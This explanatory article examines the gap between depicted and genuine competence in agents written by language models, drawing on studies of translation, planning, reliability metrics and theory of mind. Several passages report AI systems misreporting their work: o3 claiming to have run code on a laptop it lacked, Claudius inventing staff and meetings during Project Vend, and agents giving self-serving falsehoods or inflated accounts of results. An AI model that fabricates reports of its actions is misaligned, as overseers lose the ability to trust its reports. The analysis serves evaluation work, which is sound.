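# Genuine and apparent competence in agents written by language models

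## What does it mean for a language model to write an agent?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. If the text describes a locksmith kneeling in front of a safe, the model will usually go on to describe the locksmith at work. An agent, in the broad sense, is anyone or anything that pursues a goal by taking actions, so a model that continues this scene is writing an agent. The locksmith is a *character*, meaning a person or AI whose words and actions the model is writing.

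A *scene prompt* sets up a character and a task and leaves the model to write the performance. This sometimes gets a model to do real work that nobody built it for, but it can also produce text that only reads like real work. *Depicted competence* is skill that the text attributes to a character, or that a reader would credit to the character. *Genuine competence* is skill shown in work that succeeds when somebody checks it or carries it out, including on altered versions of the task. How closely the two go together depends a good deal on the kind of scene, because of how a model produces scenes.

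### How a model writes a scene

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a conditional probability distribution, P(next token | all the tokens so far). For any text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. To generate a passage, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop produces everything a character says or does.

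The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over an enormous amount of existing text and adjust its internal numbers so that the token which actually came next becomes more probable. A model with only this training is called a *base model*. Learning to predict the next token can produce other skills, because some text is hard to predict without them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. To continue that page accurately, a model needs some way of doing the multiplication. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced OpenAI's early model GPT-2, quotes a sentence from the training text whose writer admits he is no genius, adds "Je ne suis pas un imbecile", and gives the English in brackets as "I'm not a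 fool". Predicting the words in brackets amounts to translating the French.

Suppose someone wants a base model to translate that French phrase, and writes "Translate French to English:" followed by the phrase. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tried requests like this on GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, and often got no translation. The model would continue with another French sentence, or produce a row of underscores, as if for a student to fill in. These are reasonable predictions, since plenty of documents continue that way. Reynolds and McDonell's explanation is that the model's distribution covers the ways any person might continue the text, rather than the way one cooperative person would. The remedy is *conditioning*, which means changing what a model is likely to write by changing the text that comes before.

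Their scene prompt states that a French phrase is provided, gives the phrase, and ends with "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". Because this sentence describes the translation as happening now and ends in a colon, almost any sensible continuation is an English rendering of the phrase rather than more narration about the translating. The translator exists only in the text, so the model has to produce the rendering itself.

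The prompt forces the model to attempt a translation, but the translation can be bad. When Radford and colleagues had GPT-2 translate English into French (prompting it with example pairs, not a character), it scored 5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. That was slightly worse than replacing words one at a time using an automatically built dictionary. The word "flawlessly" can make good translations more probable only to the extent that training has left the model able to produce them. Reynolds and McDonell measured a clear gain over the plainest request, but that doesn't establish how much of the gain came from the word "masterful".

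Most programs draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the model gives three possible first words of the translation probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% (invented figures). At a temperature of 0.5, these become about 78%, 20% and 2%; at a temperature of 2, they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. Near zero, the program always picks the most likely token, which is how Radford and colleagues ran their translation test. A low temperature does not make the model more skilled, and if the most likely translation is wrong, the program will make the same mistake every time.

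A scene that shows a brilliant translator is one draw among many that the same prompt could have produced, which is easy to miss when reading only that scene. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a similar case, a game of twenty questions in which the model's character claims to have an object in mind. If the player asks for the object at the end and the program generates that last reply again, the new reply will sometimes name a different object, equally consistent with all the earlier answers, because no object was fixed in advance.

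Most people have never used a base model. The assistants they know have gone through *post-training*, which uses examples and rewards to turn a base model into an assistant or a working agent. According to Marks and colleagues, developers usually do this by feeding in dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjusting the model so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate. (They also regard the Assistant as a character that the model writes, which is one theory among several.) Such a model normally responds to the plain request with a translation, so the prompt no longer needs the masterful translator for his first purpose, which was to get the model to translate at all.

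### Where the character's work takes place

Unlike the work in many scenes, the translator's work is itself text. Once the English sentence is on the page, the translation is done, well or badly, and anyone who reads both languages can judge it. The same is true of a mathematician who writes out a proof. In scenes like these, the depicted work and the real work are the same words, so if the depicted work is good, the real work is too.

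Suppose a language model writes a safecracker who listens, turns the dial, and opens the safe. To write this, the model needs to have learned how heist stories go, and in those stories the safe generally opens. The scene can end that way whether its account of the technique is clumsy or masterly, because there is no real lock and the narrator can simply say that the safe opened. The character may therefore be depicted as extremely skilled even though the text would not help anyone open a safe.

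A small change in wording can turn one sort of scene into the other. If the translator prompt had ended with "translated the phrase flawlessly" and a full stop, the story could have moved on to the client's delight without ever giving the English translation. Many scenes also mix the two. If the safecracker works out the combination from a puzzle printed in the story, a reader can check her reasoning but still has to take it on trust that the door opens.

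A language model can also make up an agent's actions when it isn't writing fiction. Marks and colleagues cite a report that o3, a post-trained OpenAI model, sometimes wrote that it had run code on its own MacBook Pro, and even described making mistakes while copying a number from the screen by hand. The passage reads like a programmer's account of checking his work, but o3 had no MacBook and did none of the checking it described.

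For a model's work to happen outside its text, it needs an *agent loop*, a program that carries out the actions the model writes in a real environment and adds the real results to its text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The program sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a closing message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model writes a closing message.

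Hugging Face's *Dummy Agent Library*, a lesson in the company's online course on agents, shows what happens when the loop is missing. The prompt tells a model that it has a weather tool and should write a thought, then an action, then an "Observation" with the result. Asked about London, the model writes a correct request for the tool, but then makes up the observation (partly cloudy, 12°C) and gives a confident final answer without the tool ever having run. The fix is to stop the model just before the word "Observation", run the function, and paste in the result. The lesson's function is itself a stand-in that returns sunny weather for any city, so the loop guarantees only that the observation comes from outside the model, and its accuracy depends on the function.

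When an agent acts in a real environment, whether a command runs or money leaves an account no longer depends on what the text says. Shanahan and colleagues point out that role-played actions then have real consequences, and that someone tricked into sending money would take little comfort in knowing the agent was only playing a part. The model is still partly a narrator, because it normally ends a run by reporting what it did. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or changing a booking, and judged each run mainly by the state of the company's database afterwards. Many failed runs had made valid changes to the database and finished cleanly, so someone reading only the closing message could easily have judged them successful.

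None of this corresponds exactly to the difference between base models and post-trained ones, since a base model can run in an agent loop and a post-trained model can write a story about a heist.

### Two meanings of "not trained on"

People often say that language models do things they were never trained to do, and translation was one of the early examples. This can mean that the task was untrained or that it was novel. An *untrained task* is one that no training was aimed at, though the training text may contain many examples of it. A *novel task* is one with no examples or close equivalents in anything the model was trained on. Success at a novel task would be much stronger evidence of general skill.

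Translation by a base model is untrained, in that nobody set out to teach it, but it is not novel, because the training data contains translations. Radford and colleagues filtered non-English pages out of GPT-2's training text, but about 10 megabytes of French got through. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) reports the most thorough check, a search of the training data of Google's PaLM model. Briakou and colleagues found over 30 million translated sentence pairs, covering all 44 languages they looked at, though only 0.34% of the training passages contained such a pair. One of the most frequent layouts for the pairs was language names followed by a colon, the format researchers commonly use to request a translation. Briakou and colleagues conclude that none of these languages is "truly zero-shot" for PaLM, where zero-shot means doing a task with no worked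 examples in the prompt.

They also trained smaller models with the detected pairs removed. At one billion parameters, translation into English from the most common languages fell by 7.4 BLEU points. At eight billion, it fell by about two or three. So the accidental examples mattered, but less as models grew. They did not test whether the loss would disappear at PaLM's full size. Their search also could not detect translations of single words or short phrases, so even the models with the detected pairs removed had probably been trained on some translations.

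Building a really novel task takes work. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a set of small turn-based games that come with no instructions or stated goal and avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols. The foundation required each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. As a practical test, it asked whether one program could solve two of the games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too alike.

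The foundation's earlier puzzles present coloured grids to the model as arrays of digits. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's written reasoning referred to the digits by their correct colours, although the prompt neither named the test nor explained the code. This suggests that the model's training data included many similar puzzles, though it doesn't prove that the model had met the particular puzzles in the test, which were private. The foundation thinks that enough similar puzzles can remove much of the need to adapt to a new one. Novelty is therefore a matter of degree, and calling a task novel is a claim about training data, which outsiders can seldom search.

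### What "reliably" asks for

One scene in which an agent acts competently shows only that a language model can write such a scene. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) argues similarly that saying language models can do something means that somebody has found a simulated entity that can do it, while saying they cannot means only that nobody has found one yet. This is a fair account of "can", but it doesn't help someone who wants the next refund to go through, because one success doesn't show that the agent is reliable.

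Whether an agent is competent has to be a question about how often it succeeds. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and separate tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which researchers call pass@k. The chance that all k tries succeed is pᵏ, written pass^k. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. Over three tries, it has about a 97% chance of getting at least one right and a 34.3% chance of getting all three right. Pass@k is the relevant measure for someone who generates three translations and keeps the best, while pass^k is the relevant one for an agent that acts unsupervised.

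Real agents are lumpier than this. Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks twenty times:

| Model | Average success on one try | Tasks solved on all 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 succeeded on all twenty tries for nearly half of the tasks. If it had a 66.5% chance at every task, it would have done so for only about 0.03% of them. Its success rate must therefore vary widely between tasks, with many that it nearly always completes and others that it usually fails. Kimi-K3 is only nine points behind on a single try, but people could safely give it far fewer tasks. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once, so a demonstration with retries would make it look excellent.

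An average success rate hides whether an agent succeeds reliably on some tasks or intermittently on all of them. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes many papers for reporting only the single-try success rate, often from a single run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring consistency directly. Its measure is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task over repeated runs. An agent that always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while one that succeeds 70% of the time on every task scores 0.16. An agent that fails at everything also scores 1, so the measure is informative only alongside the success rate.

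Repeating an identical prompt has limits too. A translator scene run twenty times at near-zero temperature will produce much the same sentence each time, so even a perfect record would cover only one phrase in one wording. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also reword the instructions without changing their meaning, and compare the agent's success rate before and after.

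## How can one tell real skill from a convincing description of it?

Counting an agent's successes is useful only if someone can tell them from failures. This is hard when a character exists only in text, because the same text contains both the work and the suggestion that the work went well. An evaluator can carry out the steps the character describes, inspect what the character produced, change the task to see whether the work changes correctly, or compare what the model can explain with what it can do. Each check can miss mistakes that another would catch.

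### A scene about a flat tyre

Changing a tyre makes a good example, because the procedure is short and the order matters. The Tire Reviews' *How to Change a Flat Tire* fits most of it into one sentence, *How to Safely Change a Tire* adds some precautions at the start, and Consumer Reports adds the wheel cover:

1. Set the parking brake and put chocks on both sides of the wheel diagonally opposite the flat.
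2. Take off the wheel cover, if there is one.
3. Loosen the nuts, but leave them on.
4. Jack up the car until the flat tyre is clear of the ground.
5. Take the nuts off completely, then the wheel.
6. Fit the spare and tighten the nuts by hand.
7. Lower the car.
8. Tighten the nuts fully.

The order matters mainly because of the nuts. Great Water 360 Auto Care's *Five Steps to Change a Flat Tire*, a garage's guide, explains that the nuts are very tight and that the car may rock or shift while someone removes them. AAA's *How to Change a Tire in 11 Easy Steps* warns that a jack in the wrong place can fail and let the car fall. Any hard pulling on the wrench, whether to loosen the nuts or to tighten them, therefore has to happen while all four wheels are on the ground. Steps 2 to 8 can be arranged in 5,040 ways, and only one is both possible and safe.

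Here is an invented scene of the sort a language model might write:

> Ruth had done this on worse roads. She popped off the hubcap and laid it on the gravel to hold the nuts, set the jack under the sill, and cranked until the wheel hung clear. She nudged a chock behind the front tyre. The nuts had rusted tight. She put her full weight on the wrench, felt the first one give, and worked her way round the other four, dropping each into the hubcap. The spare went on in one easy lift. She leaned on the wrench until every nut had stopped moving, then let the car down and wiped her hands.

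Ruth seems to know what she is doing, and using the hubcap as a tray is a nice touch. But she lifts the car before she places the chock or loosens the nuts, so she throws her full weight on the wrench while the car is on the jack. She does this again when she tightens the nuts. She also puts the spare on without ever taking the flat wheel off. A reader can easily miss one or more of these mistakes because they have no consequences in the story.

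Somebody who followed Ruth's steps literally on a real car would get stuck as soon as they reached the missing step. But a person who had changed a tyre before would probably take off the flat without noticing that the text had left it out. A helpful tester can accidentally repair a bad plan this way. Carrying out the steps also takes time, and in this case could injure the tester.

Inspecting the product would be safer but less informative. A mechanic who looked at the car afterwards might find the spare on straight and the nuts tight, but wouldn't know that Ruth had nearly pulled the car off its jack. This limitation matters less when the work is itself text, like a translation. Inspectors also make mistakes, and some agents pass a check without doing the work.

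Changing the task helps to rule out copying. A model has probably trained on many guides to changing a tyre, so if it writes a scene in which Ruth does the steps in the right order, it may only be copying the guides. Suppose the scene instead opens with the car already on the jack and every nut still tight. Ruth should lower the car before loosening the nuts, a step the usual sequence doesn't include at that point. Or one of the nuts could be a locking nut. Consumer Reports notes that these need a special socket, usually kept with the spare or in the glove box. If Ruth carries on with the ordinary wrench, the model is following the usual sequence rather than responding to the details of the scene. But an altered task may be harder for reasons unrelated to copying, and the altered version may also be common in the training data.

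One could also ask the model for a plain list of steps and compare it with the scene. If the list is right and Ruth still gets the order wrong, the model can produce the relevant knowledge but did not use it in the story.

### Ordering mistakes in everyday scenes

James (2026) wrote *Socks Before Shoes* after seeing people claim that language models were writing no better than they had a few years earlier. He remembered that GPT-2's characters used to take off their socks before their shoes, and he tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic for similar mistakes. He gave them six prompts, asking for scenes in which someone undresses for bed, dresses for a wedding, changes the bed linen, changes a flat tyre, does the laundry or paints a room. Each prompt listed the objects involved, which for the tyre were a scissor jack, a wrench, a spare, two chocks and a hubcap. Every model wrote each scene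 three times, and James counted the mistakes, such as a character removing the same tyre twice.

Newer models generally made fewer mistakes. GPT-3.5-turbo made the most, and Claude Fable 5 was the only model that made none. Several models made mistakes on each of the six prompts, so none of the procedures was trivial.

This is decent evidence of a trend but much weaker evidence about any one model, since each wrote only eighteen scenes. A model that made an ordering mistake in one scene out of twenty would still have about a 40% chance of writing eighteen clean ones. James did the counting himself. A scene with no ordering mistakes can still be wrong in other ways, for example if the jack is placed where it would slip. All six procedures are common in guides and stories, so none is a novel task. The results also don't show how much of the improvement came from better base models and how much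 from better post-training.

### Plans that people liked and a simulator could not run

James was reading stories, so he had to judge for himself whether the steps would work. An older experiment compared human judgements with a program's attempts to run the steps. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) showed base models one worked example of a household chore, then gave them the name of a different chore, such as "make breakfast". They tried to run the resulting plans in VirtualHome, a simulated household that supports 42 basic actions, such as walking and opening. For each of 88 chores, ten people also judged whether the plan would complete it.

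| Author of the plans | Judged correct | Simulator could run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 29.3% | 39.4% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 77.9% | 7.8% |
| GPT-3, with steps matched to allowed actions | 66.1% | 73.1% |
| People | 70.1% | 100% |

People rated GPT-3's plans higher than plans written by other people, yet the simulator could run fewer than one in twelve of GPT-3's. The people had written their plans in an interface that allowed only valid steps, which guaranteed that the plans would run but limited how complete they could be. GPT-3 had no such interface, so its low success rate does not by itself show that it only sounded competent. Some of its failures would matter in a real kitchen, such as taking milk from a fridge that nobody has opened. Others were only a matter of wording, such as "microwave the chocolate milk", which any person would understand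 but the simulator could not interpret.

Huang and colleagues then added a second language model. After GPT-3 wrote each step, the second model replaced it with the most similar of 47,522 steps the simulator allowed, and GPT-3 then wrote the next one. They also showed GPT-3 a worked example that was closer to the chore it had to plan. GPT-3 had no further training, but the simulator could now run 73% of its plans. This suggests that much of the original failure came from a mismatch between GPT-3's wording and the simulator's. But people judged a smaller share of the plans correct, partly because the matching garbled combined steps, such as brushing one's teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste, and partly because some plans now stopped too early.

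The GPT-2 results show why neither column is reliable alone. GPT-2's plans ran fairly often, but mostly because it had repeated the worked example instead of addressing the chore it was given. For "Go to sleep", it wrote only "Go to bed". Huang and colleagues think that human judges sometimes passed plans like this because they also overlooked the missing common-sense steps, the same mistake the helpful tester makes by taking off Ruth's flat wheel for her.

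All of these models are now very old, so the percentages are out of date. The experiment still shows that a sensible plan can fail to run, and that a plan can run without errors and still not do the job.

### Work that never happened

Huang and colleagues knew that nobody had made breakfast yet, but someone who reads an invented report of finished work, such as o3's story about its laptop, may not know that nothing was done. That story comes from a 2025 study by the research lab Transluce, which tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's model. Inspecting the product does not always expose the invention, because a model may state the right number but falsely claim that it was checked by running code.

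The problem remains when a model is put in an agent loop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, set prices, chat with customers and ask people from a partner company, Andon Labs, to restock the shelves. For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

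At the end of March, Claudius described a restocking conversation with Sarah at Andon Labs, but no one by that name worked there. It then wrote that it had gone to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional address, to sign a contract in person. The next morning it wrote that it would deliver products to customers itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to email Anthropic's security team. Its notes later recorded a meeting with security that never took place.

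Anthropic does not know what triggered this. The details are what one would expect in text about a human shopkeeper, who would have colleagues, sign contracts and deliver things. The prompt had called Claudius the owner of a vending machine and given it a home office, although it also said that Claudius was a digital agent. Claudius had no tool for moving around the office, so it received no real result that contradicted the story about the blazer.

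One can tell real skill from a convincing description by comparing what an agent writes with a log of what its tools did. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* suggests that agents rarely say when they have made something up. AI Digest's staff ran 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each in a shared environment. They saw many self-serving falsehoods, but never a clear case in which an agent wrote in its reasoning that it would lie and then did so. Agents' write-ups of their own research can be inflated too. A log can confirm that a command ran, but not that it was the right command.

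### Same structure, different content

Ruth's locking nut changes one detail in one scene. To measure how much a model depends on familiar content, researchers can keep the structure of a task and swap the content systematically. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) does this with nested sentences. In "the dog the cat chased", the cat does the chasing, but someone going by what usually happens would assume the dog does. The study gives models sentences with identical structure and either plausible or implausible content, then asks questions about them. A model that relied on grammar alone should do equally well on both.

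On easy questions about moderately complex sentences, accuracy without extended reasoning was 84.1% when the content was plausible and 66.9% when it was not. Some of the apparent skill with grammar was therefore probably guessing based on knowledge of the world. On the more complex sentences, letting Claude reason before answering raised its accuracy on easy questions by 48.9 points for implausible content and only 13.7 points for plausible content, so reasoning seems to have made it rely less on plausibility. Gemini and DeepSeek instead gained more on the plausible sentences. Claude's accuracy on the hard questions still reached only about 60%.

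Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, came across this test by accident in 2023. He was moving old software to a Mac with Apple's M1 chip and asked ChatGPT about a technique that had stopped working. In *What Will Transformers Transform?*, Brooks writes that the answer began by referring to M1 Macs and went on for several paragraphs, but gave an explanation that was completely wrong for them, though accurate for older Macs. A reader who did not own an M1 Mac would have had no reason to doubt it. Later that year, in an interview that Futurism quotes, Brooks said that language models are good at saying "what an answer should sound like".

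### What a good performance is evidence of

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), an essay for MIT Technology Review, Brooks gave a general explanation for why people are misled this way. We constantly judge people by small samples of what they do, he wrote. If a stranger gives us sensible directions, we assume she can also tell us how to pay for the bus. If someone says a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume he knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone can eat one. These assumptions usually work, because in people such abilities go together. An image-labelling program could produce the same caption, but according to Brooks it had "no chance" of answering those questions about Frisbees. He concluded that when a machine performs a task as well as a person, we cannot assume it has the other abilities we would expect of that person.

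Exams depend on the same kind of inference. New Savanna's *Competence and Performance in Bench-marking LLMs* (2024) points out that a bar exam doesn't test whether someone can meet clients or negotiate with other lawyers. The exam is good enough for sorting people, but a language model's passing mark should not be taken as a sign of overall skill as a lawyer. A writing teacher makes a similar point in Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence*. He had ChatGPT write a story about a project manager, then a research methods statement describing the field notes and recorded interviews the story was supposedly based on. A student who wrote that statement honestly would have shown that she could do fieldwork, but ChatGPT had only followed a request to write it.

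In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) wrote that chess programs play better than any human but have nowhere near human-level competence at chess, because they cannot explain good moves or teach them. He uses "competence" more broadly than "genuine competence" as defined above, since a program that reliably wins is genuinely competent at winning. His argument counts against assuming that a program with one skill also has related skills, but not against any skill that somebody has tested directly.

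Current language models can easily answer the questions in the Frisbee example, because their training text covers people, parks and weather as well as captions. The gap between performing one task and performing related ones has narrowed a great deal since 2017. We trust the stranger who gives directions because we have met many people and know which abilities tend to come together, and enough experience with a particular model could justify similar inferences about it. This refutes the blanket version of Brooks's claim, that human-style generalizations do not apply to machines. But the burden of proof remains where he put it, because somebody first has to show that the two abilities go together in the model.

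In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) still expects that developers will have to surround language models with other mechanisms to constrain them.

### Explaining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to measure this kind of problem. It defines an interpretation of a concept, such as the haiku, as any function *f* that labels each example valid (1) or invalid (0), and uses *f\** for the correct one. People misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. Someone who believes the middle line has eight syllables, for instance, will get all her haikus wrong in the same way.

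A small set of questions can therefore catch every misunderstanding that people have. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal such set a keystone. If a human interpretation agrees with *f\** on the keystone, it agrees with *f\** everywhere, which is why a short exam can test a person's grasp of a large subject. But a model may misunderstand haikus in ways that no person does. It can then answer every keystone question correctly and still have an *f* that differs from *f\**. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of the same name.

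"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tests whether models that can define a concept can also use it. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify examples of the same concepts, generate examples under given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. Where the definition had been correct, the average failure rate was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to follow it when asked to write in it, and then correctly judged that its own words did not rhyme.

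The figure of 0.55 looks worse than it is because it is double the actual error rate. The models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples. Random guessing gets half of the classification questions wrong, and the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that this doubling inflates the numbers. The complaint does not apply to the two figures of 0.40, which are not doubled.

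The post's other, more serious objection is that people also fail to apply things they can explain. Many could define a Shakespearean sonnet but not write a correct one. Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often people who know the definitions fail the same tasks. They checked this only "qualitatively", by presenting failures that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. So the study shows a large gap between defining and using concepts in these models, but not how much larger the gap is than in people. They did check whether a correct definition was too weak a test of understanding, by also requiring several correct classifications. Models that passed this stricter test did only modestly better on further questions.

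Another of their measurements doesn't need a human comparison. A model writes an example, or a deliberate non-example, of a concept, and in a separate query classifies what it wrote. If the two disagree, the model has made a mistake in at least one of them. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 and o3-mini 0.03, so this kind of inconsistency isn't inherent to language models.

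A low score is weaker evidence, because a model with a consistent misconception would also score 0. And o3-mini did badly on a related test, in which each model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. Its failure rate there was 0.66, again on a doubled scale.

All of these models are now old. A more recent study, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. It compares how well models answer direct questions about a character's beliefs with how well they apply those beliefs, for example to predict what the character will do. The results suggest that the size of the gap depends heavily on the task. On the SimpleToM benchmark, models did between 21.0 and 71.9 points worse on applied questions than on direct ones. On OpenToM, they ranged from 8.5 points worse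 to slightly better. On a third benchmark, a Qwen model did 7.3 points better on the applied questions. The study also tries interventions, including step-by-step reasoning, and finds the gap "partially recoverable".

The reversed result illustrates that this test works better in one direction. If an agent explains a task correctly and then does it badly, that is good evidence that the explanation was not enough. But a poor explanation is no evidence against good work, since people can also do many things that they explain badly.

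### Characters who have to know what others know

Many capable characters would need theory of mind to do their jobs. A negotiator or a shopkeeper has to act on what the other person believes, even if that belief is false. In *Doing Things with Words*, Lombardi and Lenci (2025) tested for this ability with Concordia, a system in which a language model writes each character separately, using that character's own memories. Another component, the Game Master, narrates the consequences of the characters' actions.

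Lombardi and Lenci ran 200 simulations, 40 in each of five versions. In one of their scenarios, a speaker asks, "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. If only the listener knows about the handle, she should take the question as a request and explain that the window won't open. If only the speaker knows, the listener should try to open it. If both know, and each knows that the other knows, they expect her to take the words literally, as a question about whether the window can still be opened. Only the beliefs change between these cases, so a stock reply to a familiar request can't be right every time.

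The model had to choose the listener's next action from four options. Its accuracy was consistently low, with no clear pattern across the five versions, and telling each character outright what the other knew made no significant difference. The model also did poorly as Game Master. It rated how well the effects it had narrated fitted the situation, and no average exceeded 2.11 out of 5. Two human annotators checked these ratings.

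This result is discouraging for anyone who writes scenes with several characters, but it comes from a single small model. The experiments used GPT-4o-mini in November 2024, although the study's abstract refers to GPT-4. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. If two people both know that the handle is broken, one might still say "Can you open the window?" to ask the other to try.

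## Where would a character's skill come from?

A base model learns to predict text, and nobody teaches it to negotiate or repair cars. People wrote most of that text, usually because they wanted something, and what they wrote depended on what they knew. Several researchers think that a model has to learn about these people to predict their text well, and that its characters get their skill from what it has learned.

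### Working out who is writing

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a model predicting the next word sometimes infers a rough, partial picture of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and of the people mentioned in it. Andreas also argues that this picture then shapes what the model writes, much as a person's beliefs and intentions shape what that person says.

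In one of his examples, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. If the prompt calls Pat a physicist, the model has Pat predict that they will fall at the same rate. If the prompt instead says that Pat has never seen the demonstration, the model has Pat predict that the ball will land first, and then explains why Pat is wrong. The model could evidently produce the right physics in both cases, but it gave Pat the belief that suited Pat. (Andreas used a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already post-trained to follow instructions, so the example is not evidence about a base model alone.)

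To explain why prediction would lead to this, Andreas describes how a text comes about. A person has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I because of them, and produces an utterance U because of the intention. The probability of any given text is then

p(U) = Σ p(U | I) × p(I | B, D) × p(B, D),

where the sum runs over all possible beliefs, desires and intentions. Training shows the model only U. But the opening of a document is evidence about B, D and I, and a model that can estimate them will predict the rest more accurately. Andreas imagines a sentence that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Few people believe this, so to continue the sentence plausibly a model needs some idea of what else such a person would believe.

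Andreas tested the idea on a toy encyclopedia. One type of author believed one set of statements, a second type believed another, and a third believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article contained ten statements by a single author, with no label for the author's type. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles. About a third of the articles it then wrote fitted each type. By the fifth token of an article, a linear formula applied to the network's internal state could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for the first type, the network wrote that type's statements 89% of the time. The network had learned to keep to one author's beliefs within an article, even though the encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself.

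For evidence from real text, Andreas cites other researchers' experiments. In one, researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit came to track whether a review was favourable, and fixing that unit at its highest or lowest value controlled whether the network wrote praise or complaints. In another, researchers edited a model's internal representation of a beaker so that it represented the beaker as empty, and the model then never wrote an instruction to pour it out.

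Andreas's evidence about desires comes from a set of questions chosen because the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the model's answers were truthful. A prompt that attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had thought carefully about them, raised this to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. None of the prompts contained any of the answers, so the model must have been able to produce many truthful answers that it did not give by default.

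Andreas doesn't claim that models do any of this reliably. Even Professor Smith got 42% of the questions wrong. GPT-3 also wrote a narrator who had never eaten grilled cheese before her mother died, but then remembered her mother always making it for her as a child. Andreas says the experiments show narrow aspects of belief and desire that are useful for particular tasks, and notes that they were all done in English.

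This theory also doesn't fully explain skill, because a model could work out what someone is trying to do without being able to do it. It might correctly infer that the narrator of a passage is a heart surgeon who intends to repair a valve, and still write the wrong next step. Other experiments suggest that models track how skilled an author is as well as what the author believes, but even a model that recognizes skill may be unable to reproduce it.

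### A ceiling but no floor

When Pat gets the physics wrong, the mistake belongs to Pat and not to the model. The simulator view, which became popular among AI safety researchers in 2022, makes this separation general. The model supplies the rules for how text continues, and the characters are what those rules produce from a particular beginning. One model can write both players in a chess game without favouring either. (The word "simulator" does not imply that the model contains a working copy of anyone's mind. It describes the text that comes out, and the model may produce that text in ways that have little in common with how a person thinks.)

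On this view, a model can write characters with any degree of skill up to its own. It can write unskilled ones because training rewards accurate predictions rather than good work. The training text includes beginners' chess games and wrong homework answers, and a model that predicts a beginner well has to predict the blunders too. A better base model therefore doesn't automatically write more skilled characters, because it also gets better at writing realistic mistakes. This fits well with the results on the questions with misleading answers, where large models given the ordinary prompt were more likely than small ones to answer wrongly, presumably because they had learned the popular misconceptions more thoroughly.

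A character can be ignorant of facts the model has learned. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can write Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If post-training penalized the model for discussing the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to switch from Alice to Bob whenever the subject came up. If asked who won an event there, Bob would honestly say that he did not know.

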